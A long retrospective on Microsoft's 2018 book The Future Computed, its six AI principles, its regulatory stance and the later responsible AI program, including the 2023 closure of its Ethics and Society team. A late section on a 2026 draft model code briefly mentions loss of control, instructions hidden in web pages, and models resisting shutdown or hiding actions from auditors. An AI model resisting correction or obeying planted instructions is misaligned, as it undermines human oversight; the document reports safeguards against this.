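# Microsoft's "The Future Computed" (2018) and its responsible AI program in retrospect

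## What the 2018 book said: six principles and a plan for regulation

*The Future Computed* is a short book on artificial intelligence and its effects on society that Microsoft released in January 2018. It sets out six principles for people who build and use AI systems: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It also presents a view of how and when governments should regulate AI and includes a long chapter on jobs. Microsoft later built its responsible AI program on these principles. The program consists of the committees, central office, internal rulebook and reviews that govern how Microsoft's own teams develop AI.

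Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, and Harry Shum, who led its AI and research group, signed the foreword. In the blog post announcing the book, also titled *The Future Computed*, they explained that their teams wrote the chapters. The acknowledgements list 38 contributors, so the text is better read as company policy than as the opinions of two executives. In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI*, Smith said the technology industry had been discussing these questions a good deal and he wanted the book to bring other people into the discussion.

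In 2018, each AI system did one kind of task. Microsoft's researchers had announced in 2015 that their software could identify objects in a standard set of photographs as accurately as people, and in 2017 that it could transcribe recorded conversations about as well as professional transcribers, with an error rate of 5.1 percent. Microsoft wrote that most progress had come in narrow tasks such as playing a game or predicting traffic, and that there was "a long way to go" before computers had general intelligence. It didn't predict when that would happen, but said AI could not yet begin to compete with a child's ability to understand the world. The foreword, looking ahead to 2038, still describes AI as a personal assistant that books restaurants, summarizes meetings and answers routine email. The principles suit that kind of technology, and most of the examples concern systems that score,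 sort or recommend for a single purpose.

### The six principles

Microsoft defines fairness to mean that AI systems should treat all people fairly and should not affect similarly situated groups in different ways. Two patients with similar symptoms should get the same treatment advice, and two applicants with similar finances should get the same answer on a loan. *The Future Computed* does not say who counts as "similar," though the definition depends heavily on it. Unfairness can start with gaps in the training data, as when a face recognition system trained only on adult faces misreads children. It can also come from complete data. A hiring tool trained on public employment records will learn that most software developers are men, and may then favor men, even at a company that is trying to hire more women.

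People can also make an accurate system unfair by misreading its results. Microsoft's example is a bank whose software gives some applicants a 70 percent risk of default. If that figure is exactly right and the bank lends to 100 people with that score, 70 will default and 30 will repay. A loan officer who takes the score to mean "bad credit risk" and refuses everyone turns away the 30 who would have repaid. *The Future Computed* recommends training staff to understand what a prediction means, so that they can add their own judgment to it.

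The example works better as a lesson in reading probabilities than as a case of injustice. If a default costs the bank the whole loan, the 30 good borrowers would have to pay about 233 percent interest for the bank to break even on the group. Most lenders who understood the score would still refuse all 100. A loan officer's judgment helps the 30 only when the officer knows something about them that isn't in the software's data.

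*The Future Computed* gives developers fairly general advice on fairness. It says design teams should reflect the diversity of the world and include experts in the subject, such as consumer credit specialists for a credit scoring system. People should keep primary responsibility for consequential decisions, and industry and universities should develop methods for checking whether training data is representative. Shum was blunter when he spoke to Axios, saying that there was "a lot of bias" in existing algorithms and that nobody yet had the solution. He said he would like Microsoft to have tests that an AI system must pass before it ships, like those it already had for accessibility.

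Reliability and safety means that AI systems should perform reliably and safely in normal use, in unexpected conditions and under attack. Microsoft asked developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to work and then test it in difficult ones, such as dim light for a system that spots misplaced objects. It also asked them to guard against malicious data, give users a way to report problems, and decide in advance when the system should hand control to a human.

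The main example is a research system for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It learned that people with asthma died of pneumonia less often than the general population. This was true, but the system did not account for why. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so these patients received faster and more thorough care, which lowered their death rate. Software that treats a low death rate as a low risk might recommend against admitting them, which would take away the treatment that had been keeping them alive. Researchers caught the mistake, but checking the predictions against more of the same hospital records would probably not have exposed it, since the predictions fitted the records. Finding it took people who knew how hospitals treat asthma, which is why Microsoft wanted subject experts involved both in design and after a system goes into use.

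One of the six principles is that AI systems should be secure and respect privacy. The argument is partly commercial, because people will not share the data that AI needs unless they trust whoever holds it. The book says developers should comply with privacy law, give people control over the use of their data, record when and on what terms they collected it, and audit access to it. Microsoft also recommended technical protections such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that results reveal very little about any one person, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

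Inclusiveness means that AI systems should "empower everyone and engage people". Most of the discussion is about disability. *The Future Computed* says designers should look for barriers that unintentionally exclude people, and that AI can remove some barriers, for example by transcribing speech in real time for people who cannot hear it. In a looser passage, it also calls for digital assistants with emotional intelligence, which should check that they have understood a request and help users see what the software has inferred about them.

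Transparency means that AI systems should be understandable, especially when they help make decisions that affect people's lives. Microsoft argued that publishing the algorithm rarely achieves this. A deep neural network, the type of model behind most recent advances, finds subtle patterns in data but produces no readable explanation of them. Developers should therefore describe the main elements of a system as completely and clearly as they can, and consider whether a simpler model could replace a model that is hard to explain.

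Accountability, the only principle about people rather than systems, holds that those who design and deploy AI must answer for how it operates. *The Future Computed* says companies should borrow practices from healthcare and privacy, check periodically that staff follow them and that the practices work, and use internal review boards for difficult questions. In the same chapter, Microsoft announced a new internal body of its own, the Aether Committee.

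*The Future Computed* calls transparency and accountability "foundational principles" that make the other four effective. It argues explicitly that explanations make it easier to notice bias, errors and unintended results, and that without them nobody could check a developer's claim to meet the other principles. The book leaves the case for accountability more to the reader, but one reason is that someone must have the duty to fix a fault once it is found. In his foreword to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), Smith wrote that the company had identified a single bedrock principle in 2018, accountability, although the 2018 book names both.

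### Principles first, law later

None of this is binding, and Microsoft did not claim it was. The company argued that AI was already subject to the law, because rules on privacy, credit, employment, health data and car safety apply to a decision whether or not software helped make it. Smith and Shum expected "AI law" to become a legal field of its own, as privacy law had. They also expected new rules specific to AI, and their question was about the order and timing.

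*The Future Computed* proposed four stages, with regulation last. First, the technology has to mature. Then people need to agree on the principles that should govern it. Next, developers and users work out and share best practices for following those principles. After that, governments are in a better position to write rules for everyone. The book's reason for waiting is that a legislature that acts before the basic issues are clear may regulate the wrong thing and hold back useful technology.

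The model for this is the history of privacy law. In 1973 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published a report on the government's growing computer files about citizens that set out general principles called the Fair Information Practices. These shaped later American laws on personal data in education, healthcare and finance. They also influenced laws in Germany and France and the privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD guidelines influenced the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 and its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Microsoft concluded that the principles lasted because they did not depend on any particular technology, so legislators could keep building on them even as American and European law diverged.

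The first comprehensive European privacy law came 22 years after the 1973 report, and the GDPR took effect 45 years after it. Smith and Shum expected AI law to develop faster. They wrote that legal rules would probably take more than a couple of years and almost certainly less than two decades, which puts the latest date at about 2038.

For the meantime, the book has several specific proposals:

- **Liability.** Courts should judge injuries caused by AI under the ordinary law of negligence, which makes a company pay if it failed to take reasonable care. Microsoft argued that this encourages careful conduct without discouraging useful products, and that society already knew how to live with automated systems. The drawback is that an injured person has to show what the company did wrong, which is hard when even the developers cannot fully explain the system.

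- **Public data.** Governments should open their datasets to AI developers on equal terms and fund ways of using personal data without identifying anyone. Privacy law should take account of context. A name in a company directory needs less protection than the same name in an adoption record.

- **Competition.** Authorities should watch for firms that control unique datasets, and for pricing algorithms that arrive at the same price without any agreement between the firms using them. Existing competition law could probably handle both.

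- **Government use.** Public agencies should adopt AI themselves, partly to learn at first hand what good practice requires, and should encourage smaller businesses to do the same.

The chapter on jobs recommends that governments clarify the legal status of people who find work through online platforms and let workers keep their benefits when they change jobs. It also calls for more computer science in schools, more retraining for adults, and hiring based more on skills and less on degrees.

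A skeptic could say that this approach suited Microsoft. While governments wait for principles to settle, the companies that sell AI decide what those principles require and face no fines for breaching them. The interim proposals also suited the company. Negligence, the proposed liability standard, already applied to software. Competition law would stay the same, although the news site GeekWire pointed out when the book appeared that a handful of technology companies, including Microsoft, held the world's largest datasets. Governments that adopted AI could buy it from Microsoft, and an earlier chapter describes a Microsoft system in use at Australia's Department of Human Services.

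In the foreword to Microsoft's book, Smith and Shum called the view that ethical principles and best practices were all that was needed "unrealistic and even misguided". They argued that criminals would find uses for AI, as they had used the postal service for mail fraud and the telegraph for wire fraud. A new generation of laws would be needed, and it would be a mistake to wait two decades before starting on them. This is a fair reply to the charge that Microsoft wanted no regulation, but a weaker one to the charge of delay, because the book gives no test for when principles and practices are mature enough for lawmaking to begin and proposes no particular AI statute.

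Waiting had some merit, though. A law drafted in early 2018 would have targeted single-purpose systems like the ones in the book. Five years later, Microsoft was writing about GPT-4, a model from its partner OpenAI that could do many different tasks, and about rules for the model itself.

### How Microsoft's requests changed

Microsoft waited about six months before asking for a law on one use of AI. *Facial recognition technology* (2018), published that July, made the request when the company had promised principles of its own for that use but had not yet written them. The specific request was modest, that Congress set up a bipartisan commission of experts to advise it on legislation. The post presented the possible contents of a law as questions: whether police use should be subject to human oversight, whether systems should meet a minimum standard of accuracy, whether shops should have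 to post notices or get consent, and what rights a misidentified person should have.

Microsoft argued that voluntary restraint cannot protect the public without common rules, because if one company holds back, its competitors can still sell to whoever is asking. It also thought it more sensible for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate a government. Both arguments apply to much AI besides facial recognition, and they fit poorly with the book's plan, in which companies' best practices come first. Microsoft made them that summer while under pressure to cancel a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, after people noticed a company blog post that mentioned the agency's possible use of facial recognition. Microsoft said the contract covered email, calendars and documents and involved no facial recognition. Calling on Congress to decide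 let the company avoid deciding alone, though it did say that it had turned down some facial recognition customers over human rights risks.

By May 2023 Microsoft was asking governments for much more. The main proposals in its five-point blueprint, *Governing AI*, would have governments act before harm occurs, whereas negligence law applies afterwards. AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids or water systems would need "safety brakes", a built-in way for people to shut it down. Operators would have to test these systems regularly and run them only in licensed datacenters, which would provide a second way to stop them. The most capable general-purpose models would need their own licenses, preferably from a new government agency. Companies would have to know who their customers are and label AI-generated content. For ordinary applications, Microsoft still held that existing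 law was mostly sufficient and that agencies and courts should learn to apply it to AI.

Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) contrasted Microsoft's blueprint with a Google paper from the same week, which stopped short of proposing a new agency and called for existing regulators to update their rules. By then Microsoft had moved well past the position that law should wait. The suspicion of self-interest remains, but for a different reason, since licenses are easier to get for a company that already has lawyers, safety staff and datacenters. Microsoft anticipated some of this and wrote that a power grid operator, for example, could qualify for an infrastructure license without being a giant cloud provider, but that does less for a small company that wants to build a powerful model.

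The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, six and a half years after the book came out, with most of its duties phased in over the following years. This was well within the range Smith and Shum had forecast, though the range was so wide that it would have been hard to miss. It was also much faster than privacy law had come. For the United States, the forecast is still unresolved.

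Smith's statements in 2026 do not all support the same position. In February he told a summit in India that AI companies do not need laws to do the right thing on child safety and the future of work, as Hersey reported in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* (2026). That claim is compatible with wanting laws, but it is closer than anything in the book to the view that he and Shum had called misguided.

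By July Smith was complaining that Washington had too few rules. The US government had just used export-control law to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its models over a cybersecurity risk, and had then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of a new one. Smith told Nolan, in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (2026), that the government was right to act on an urgent risk and that the most advanced models do need assessment before release. But he objected that officials had only one legal tool, which was unsuitable. The result, he said, was "regulation without transparent or complete rules", under which businesses could not plan. He wanted regulation that was light but still effective.

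In October Smith was more insistent, telling the BBC that AI faced fewer safety rules than a washing machine (Constantin, *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, 2026). He called for global regulation that included an emergency brake for AI developers (Revell, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, 2026) and a law requiring companies to write incident reports (The Jerusalem Post, *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*). In Dublin that week, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, he said that industry and governments must "act with urgency" on safety standards (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In 2018 he had warned against adopting laws before people understood the issues.

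## How the principles became internal rules

Microsoft built most of its responsible AI program after the 2018 book came out, but the Aether Committee (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research) is older. Smith writes in Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) that the company launched the committee in 2017, and that its researchers, engineers and policy experts advised on the ethics of AI and helped write the six principles, which Microsoft adopted in 2018. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) dates the first draft of the principles to 2016.

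*The Future Computed* therefore presented principles that were already backed by a committee, and those principles influenced the later program more than the book did. Neither Smith's history nor the history of the principles in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) mentions the book. The report traces the principles to the company's human rights policy. Much of the book dealt with legislation and jobs, so it gave engineers little to use apart from the principles.

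| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft drafts its AI principles |
| 2017 | It launches the Aether Committee |
| 2018 | It adopts the six principles and publishes *The Future Computed* |
| 2019 | It creates the Office of Responsible AI and issues the first Responsible AI Standard, for internal use |
| 2021 | It describes the program's "building blocks": a larger governance structure, staff training, and processes and tools |
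| 2022 | It publishes the second version of the Standard |
| 2023 | It adds requirements for generative AI |
| 2024–2025 | It adds guidance on newer capabilities, such as memory and agents, and publishes the Frontier Governance Framework |
| 2026 | It announces a rebuilt Standard, updates the framework and releases a draft code of conduct for its own models |

### Who runs the program

Aether only gives advice. The Office of Responsible AI writes the company's AI policies, coordinates their enforcement and reviews the riskiest uses. In 2025 the Office also began studying capabilities that no formal policy yet covered, such as agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, to give product teams some guidance in the meantime.

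The Responsible AI Council oversees the program and meets quarterly. Smith leads it with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business. Selected leaders in each division implement policy changes. "Champions" in the product groups give their colleagues expert help and support them day to day in following the Standard. The program's leaders also meet regularly with a committee of Microsoft's board. In the past year, the company updated its whistleblower process to address concerns about AI.

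This arrangement lets a vice president order a team to comply, but the same executives are also responsible for the sales and launch dates that a strict rule would disrupt.

Aether's current role is unclear. In the 2026 report's section on people and processes, Microsoft describes the Council, the division leaders, the champions and the board committee, but does not mention Aether. Aether may still advise from outside this chain of command, or its work may have passed to other groups.

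### From a principle to a requirement

The second version of the Responsible AI Standard took a group of researchers, engineers and policy experts a year to write. According to Microsoft's post accompanying its release, the Standard divides each principle into goals, which are outcomes that a team must try to secure. The goals for accountability include impact assessment, data governance and human oversight. Each goal has requirements, which are the steps a team must take over the life of a system. The Standard also lists tools and practices that help teams meet particular requirements.

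Microsoft's Impact Assessment is a form that a team fills in at the earliest stage of design. It records the system's purpose, the people it affects, and its intended benefits and possible harms. Microsoft published the template and a guide to it, along with Transparency Notes that explain to customers what its main AI components can and cannot do.

Reviewers can check compliance with the internal rules more easily than with the 2018 book's principles, such as accountability. They can see whether a team completed an Impact Assessment and what it wrote. A completed form doesn't prove that the team thought hard about the harms, so a lot still depends on who reads it.

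The Standard led Microsoft to change Azure Face, a cloud service that lets customers' software analyze faces in images. In 2022, while bringing the service into line with the second Standard, Microsoft decided to retire the features that inferred a person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. The relevant goal was Fit for Purpose, which requires a system to be a valid solution to the problem it is supposed to solve.

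Emotion recognition did poorly by that measure. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, and that inferences from facial expressions may not carry over from one use, region or group of people to another. They also raised privacy concerns. Microsoft decided not to offer open-ended access to technology meant to read emotions from faces.

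An ordinary fairness test might have missed this problem. Suppose a system labels smiling faces "happy," and its labels match those of human reviewers, who also label smiles "happy," equally often for every group. It would pass a comparison of error rates but still be wrong about everyone who smiles out of politeness. Fit for Purpose concerns the more basic question of whether the output means what customers will take it to mean.

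The decision ruled out only open-ended access, so Microsoft could still use the technology itself or supply it for particular purposes. The company promised careful analysis of other systems that infer emotions, whether from faces or anything else, but did not promise to ban them. Its published reasons deal mainly with emotion. They apply poorly to detecting hair or makeup, which a camera can see, and Microsoft gave no separate reasons for withdrawing those features.

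Customers could already use these features, so the case is good evidence that the Standard can lead Microsoft to withdraw features from the market. It is weaker evidence that the Standard stops bad ideas at the design stage, when Impact Assessments should catch them.

### Speech recognition and synthetic voices

Microsoft drew two other lessons from its own products. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text systems across the technology industry made nearly twice as many errors for members of some Black and African American communities as for white users. Microsoft reviewed its own process and found that its testing before release had not properly accounted for how speech varies between backgrounds and regions. It hired a sociolinguist, an expert in how language differs between social groups, and tried to collect more varied recordings, which raised the question of how to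 gather data from a community respectfully.

The company wrote the approach into the Standard's fairness goals and concluded that experts should join a project early. *The Future Computed* had already recommended including subject experts on design teams and developing methods for checking whether data is representative. Two years later, Microsoft's own tests still had this gap, and outside academics were the ones who exposed it. This is a fair argument for turning advice into requirements. It is harder to judge whether the requirements worked, because Microsoft said it had tried to narrow the difference in error rates but gave no figures for the result.

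Microsoft acted on the risk that a fraudster could use its Custom Neural Voice service to impersonate someone. The service creates a synthetic voice that sounds almost identical to a real speaker. AT&T used it to let shoppers talk with Bugs Bunny, and the insurer Progressive used it for Flo, the character in its advertisements.

After a review, Microsoft restricted who could buy the service, defined its acceptable uses and added technical checks to ensure that the speaker takes part in creating the voice. It then planned similar controls for facial recognition, limiting access to customers and partners it manages directly, setting a fixed list of acceptable uses and building technical limits into the service. Existing customers got a transition period.

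Microsoft had separate codes of conduct for how customers could use its Face and text-to-speech services. It has since merged them, along with its code for generative AI, into one code for business customers, partly to fit new laws such as the EU's AI Act.

### Sensitive Uses review

The review that changed Custom Neural Voice is called Sensitive Uses. The Office of Responsible AI runs it, and a system needs it if foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

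- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with software that decides who gets healthcare first;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might;
- restrict human rights, as cameras that analyze people in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble.

Because the wording includes "misuse," a team cannot avoid review just by saying that its intentions are harmless. Microsoft also uses the review as an early sign that a system may fall into the "high-risk" categories of new AI laws.

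Microsoft says the Office has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. That latest total is nearly double the earlier average of roughly 240 a year. More than 30 percent of the recent submissions involved agents, software that operates a computer, or other autonomous tools for office work. Nearly 30 percent were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of those custom systems (roughly 28) were for healthcare and life sciences, and about a tenth (roughly 13) were for financial services.

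These figures count submissions. In its account of the review, Microsoft does not say how many cases it refused, restricted or sent back for changes. It describes the Office's role as oversight and guidance, but does not explain who decides when the Office and a product team disagree. Custom Neural Voice shows that a review can change the terms on which Microsoft sells a product, but the company chose this example, so it cannot show how often such changes happen.

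A count of refusals could be misleading. Teams may drop or redesign projects they expect the Office to reject, so a strict review could produce very few refusals. The number of cases that went ahead with new conditions would probably be more informative, and Microsoft could publish it without naming customers.

A second kind of review covers generative AI more broadly. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 such cases in the same twelve months. An employee answers a short set of factual questions about the product, and software uses the answers to assign requirements. This lets people without special training start a review, but a wrong answer could leave a risky product with lighter requirements than it needs. Microsoft says it added quality checks to the process.

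Microsoft adds testing to the paperwork for its highest-stakes products. Its AI Red Team, whose staff try to make systems fail or misbehave before attackers do, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The company also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

### The rebuilt Standard

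The 2022 Standard came out a few months before ChatGPT. Microsoft added separate requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on successive new capabilities, including the ability to remember past conversations. It rebuilt the Standard in 2025–2026, drawing on contributions from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams and an analysis of more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

The new version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom work for customers. The Deployer Chapter, the first of its kind in the Standard, applies when Microsoft deploys other companies' AI applications for its own staff or for people outside the company. The Deployer Chapter fills a gap, because a company can do harm as easily with a hiring tool it bought as with one it wrote.

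The Standard's Developer Chapter separates models, the platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Each has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology by finding out which of its features or uses call for extra checks. Scenario requirements apply only in certain cases, such as agents or the most advanced models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the company can revise these as capabilities and risks change.

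The Sensitive Interactions Policy, one set of scenario requirements, covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalization. It requires teams to use techniques that prevent a system from behaving as if it were human, and to set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Eight years earlier, in *The Future Computed* (2018), Microsoft had hoped for assistants with emotional intelligence.

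The rebuild also changes the role of the principles. In 2022 each goal belonged to a principle, so an engineer could trace a requirement back to fairness or transparency. Microsoft still calls the principles its "north star", but it describes the new Standard in terms of the type of technology, the company's role, and the steps of mapping, measuring and managing risk, which come from a framework by NIST, the US standards agency. This is probably easier for engineers to use, but it may make it harder for outsiders to see which rules implement a particular principle.

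### Loss of control

For the most capable models, the Standard applies alongside the Frontier Governance Framework, which Microsoft first published in February 2025 to address capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. In the updated *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft explains that it assesses the severity and likelihood of harm from each new risk it identifies. Risks that reach the threshold become "tracked" capabilities. Microsoft works out how each one could lead to harm and uses that analysis to guide its tests. Lesser risks go to the wider responsible AI program.

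The 2026 update addresses loss of control, the danger that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. It is unclear how much the update changed. In one part of the transparency report, Microsoft presents it as part of its preparation for emerging risks. In another, Microsoft says that the update clarifies how it tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, and that the changes do not reflect "shifts in operational policy". Both descriptions can be true if Microsoft was already tracking these risks but had not explained how, in which case the update mainly made existing practice public.

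### A code for the models themselves

In September 2026 a different division, Microsoft AI, released a draft code of conduct for the MAI models it develops. It published the draft with *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), which opened a six-week consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the draft has 37 pages.

The division had already used the word "humanist" in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman announced a team within Microsoft AI to pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence", according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and had capped the size of the models it could train. Once those limits ended, the company had more reason to decide how its own advanced models should behave.

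The draft code puts its own rules first, then the policies of the business that builds on the model, then the user's preferences (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). Web pages, files and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default, which should help against attackers who hide instructions in them. A model must not resist correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. When it works on its own, it must have an agreed stopping point and get new permission to go further. It should fail a task rather than seriously violate the code to finish it.

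Gibson (2026) noted in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that any agents to which a model delegates work must follow limits at least as strict as the model's own. The draft code also prohibits help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, whatever a customer asks.

When the draft code appeared, Microsoft was not yet using it to train models. The company planned to publish a revised version near the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The code would also not cover models from other companies that Microsoft uses or hosts. Hennis gives the example of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with a built-in MAI model. The code covers that model but not the rest of the product.

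The draft code does not replace Microsoft's other safety and governance processes, so the Standard still applies. The Standard sets rules for how employees build and release a system, while the code describes how a model should act once it is running.

Of the six principles, the draft is closest to accountability. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft had taken that principle to mean that AI must always remain under human control, and the draft turns this into specific instructions about shutdown, permission and audits. The rules against hidden actions fit transparency, and the bans on weapons and cyberattacks fit safety and security. The provisions that journalists highlighted have much less to do with fairness or inclusiveness, although they are only a selection from a long document. A model could follow all of them and still power a hiring tool that favors men, so Microsoft would still need the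 Standard, and people applying it, to catch that kind of bias.

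## The closing of the Ethics and Society team in 2023

For several years, Microsoft had a separate team, Ethics and Society, to help the people who build its products apply the six principles. The team was part of the company's AI organization and included engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft closed it in March 2023, a month after adding a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Many outsiders concluded that the company had removed people who were slowing it down. Microsoft said it had moved the work to where it would be more effective.

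### What the team did

The Office of Responsible AI wrote rules for the whole company, while Ethics and Society helped designers and engineers work out what the rules meant for a particular product. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023), which broke the news of the closure, a former member said that product staff would look at the Office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how to apply the principles and created rules in areas that had none.

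The team published some of its methods as a toolkit, which its leader introduced in Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*. One is Judgment Call, a role-playing card game in which each player reviews a planned product from the point of view of someone it would affect. A person designing a hiring tool, for example, might write as an applicant it rejected. The leader wrote that people naturally avoid conflict and that a game can make difficult conversations safer, although it does not replace research with real users.

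Community Jury is another method, in which people whom a product would affect meet its engineers and managers for at least an hour and a half, with a neutral moderator. The affected people hear from the experts and help design solutions. In Harms Modeling, a product team imagines how its technology could hurt people and rates each harm for severity, scale, probability and frequency.

Harms Modeling covers injury, denial of important services and violations of human rights, which closely match the triggers for Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review. It also covers damage to democracy and society, which has no direct counterpart in that review. A search chatbot that spread falsehoods might cause such damage without injuring anyone or causing anyone to be denied a loan.

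In 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in writing that a chatbot the company was planning could fill Facebook groups with false claims, make people worse at thinking critically and weaken society's shared basis of facts. The New York Times reported the warnings in an article that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* (2023).

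### From 30 people to none

The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people. In the summer of 2022 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that generative AI was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it, according to the Times. That October, Microsoft moved most of Ethics and Society's members to other groups, which left about seven.

John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, explained the change in a meeting with the team, according to a recording obtained by Platformer. He said the pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models and their successors "into customers hands at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move elsewhere. Scott also co-chairs the Responsible AI Council, so by Montgomery's account he was pressing for speed while also in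 charge of oversight.

One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society, which the employee called significant. Montgomery refused, saying that the pressures had not changed and that the employee did not have his view of them. But when others asked about the team's future, he said the team was not going away but "evolving". More of the work would happen inside product teams, and the central group would hand over some of its responsibilities.

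The seven who stayed joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it rushed to launch the chatbot. In December Montgomery emailed them that their work remained vital and that more teams would need their help. After the launch they recorded remaining concerns that users could become too dependent on the chatbot, be misled by its wrong answers, or think it was human because it used emojis and called itself "I". Members told Platformer that they had struggled to carry out their plans with so few people.

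On March 6, 2023, Montgomery held a video call, described in the invitation as a "business critical update", where the remaining members learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The company was then cutting 10,000 jobs, about 5 percent of its workforce, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* (2023). Some news outlets date the closure to January, when Microsoft announced the wider layoffs, but Platformer gives a more specific account that includes the time of the call.

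The recording is strong evidence that speed was a reason for the October cut, but weaker evidence about the March closure, because Montgomery made those remarks five months earlier and by March Microsoft was cutting jobs throughout the company. The two decisions are still connected, because the October cut left a team of seven that could not do the work of 30 and was easier to close.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

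The best test of the team's influence is a memo it wrote in 2022 about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. Testing had shown that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". This let anyone copy an artist's style, which threatened artists' livelihoods.

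The team also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made. It wrote that telling users they owned an image was ethically suspect if the software had reproduced someone else's work. It added that few artists had probably agreed to let their work be used as training data.

Much of the memo's argument was about Microsoft's own interests. The team warned that artists' complaints would bring bad publicity, and said Microsoft should deal with the risk before it damaged the brand. People in their position often argue this way. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviewees had little authority over products, and they got furthest when they could present an ethical problem as a matter of product quality or coming regulation. These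 arguments did not win action on many of their other concerns.

According to Platformer, the team's proposed remedies included preventing people from using living artists' names in prompts and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work for sale when someone searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and released the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team.

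Both statements could be true. Microsoft's reply, as Platformer reported it, does not specify the changes. They might have stopped the tool from imitating a named painter by some other method, or they might have addressed only lesser concerns. Trying the testers' prompts on the released version would have largely settled the question. It is also unclear from the two accounts who rejected the team's proposals, and why.

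For a marketplace, Microsoft would have had to recruit artists and arrange payments, which is a lot to do in the months before a launch. Blocking artists' names is much easier, although users can still describe a style without naming the artist, and a filter does nothing about training data. Even so, the employees' complaint is stronger for the name filter than for the marketplace.

The memo shows that the team could examine a product before release and get some response, but could not delay the release until the company accepted its advice. This is one case, however, and former employees had reason to pick one that went badly, just as Microsoft had reason to publicize its restrictions on Custom Neural Voice.

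### Microsoft's reply

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and head of its Office of Responsible AI, gave the company's fullest answer in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* on May 1, 2023. She wrote that a single team or discipline "was not going to meet our objectives". Microsoft had instead followed its approach to privacy, security and accessibility, which spreads responsibility across the company. The division leaders and "champions" were part of that approach.

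Crampton credited Ethics and Society with important early work and described its closure as the last of several changes. In 2022 Microsoft had invested in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to models such as GPT-4. It had also moved Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams to add specialist knowledge to those teams. It then made "the hard decision" to wind down the rest of the team, which affected seven people. Crampton said the company based this on its experience of which structures worked best for getting responsible AI practices adopted.

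Crampton also said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the rest, it was a core part of a job in policy, engineering, research, sales or another field. She said the number had grown since 2017 and promised more hiring, full-time assignments and training. Mackie (2023), in *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'*, pointed out that she gave no timing for the hiring and had largely confirmed Platformer's account of how the team ended. The two accounts differ mainly on the reasons. Crampton did not mention in her post the pressure for speed that Montgomery had described.

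The figures show that Microsoft was not abandoning responsible AI. Seven people are 2 percent of 350, and about 5 percent of the full-time staff if all seven worked full time. But Crampton gave no earlier total, so it is impossible to tell whether staffing had kept up with the number of AI products when Nadella wanted AI in every product. A lawyer who follows new legislation and a designer who questions a feature also count equally in the total, though only the designer does the work that Ethics and Society did. The figures don't show how many of the 350 could delay a launch.

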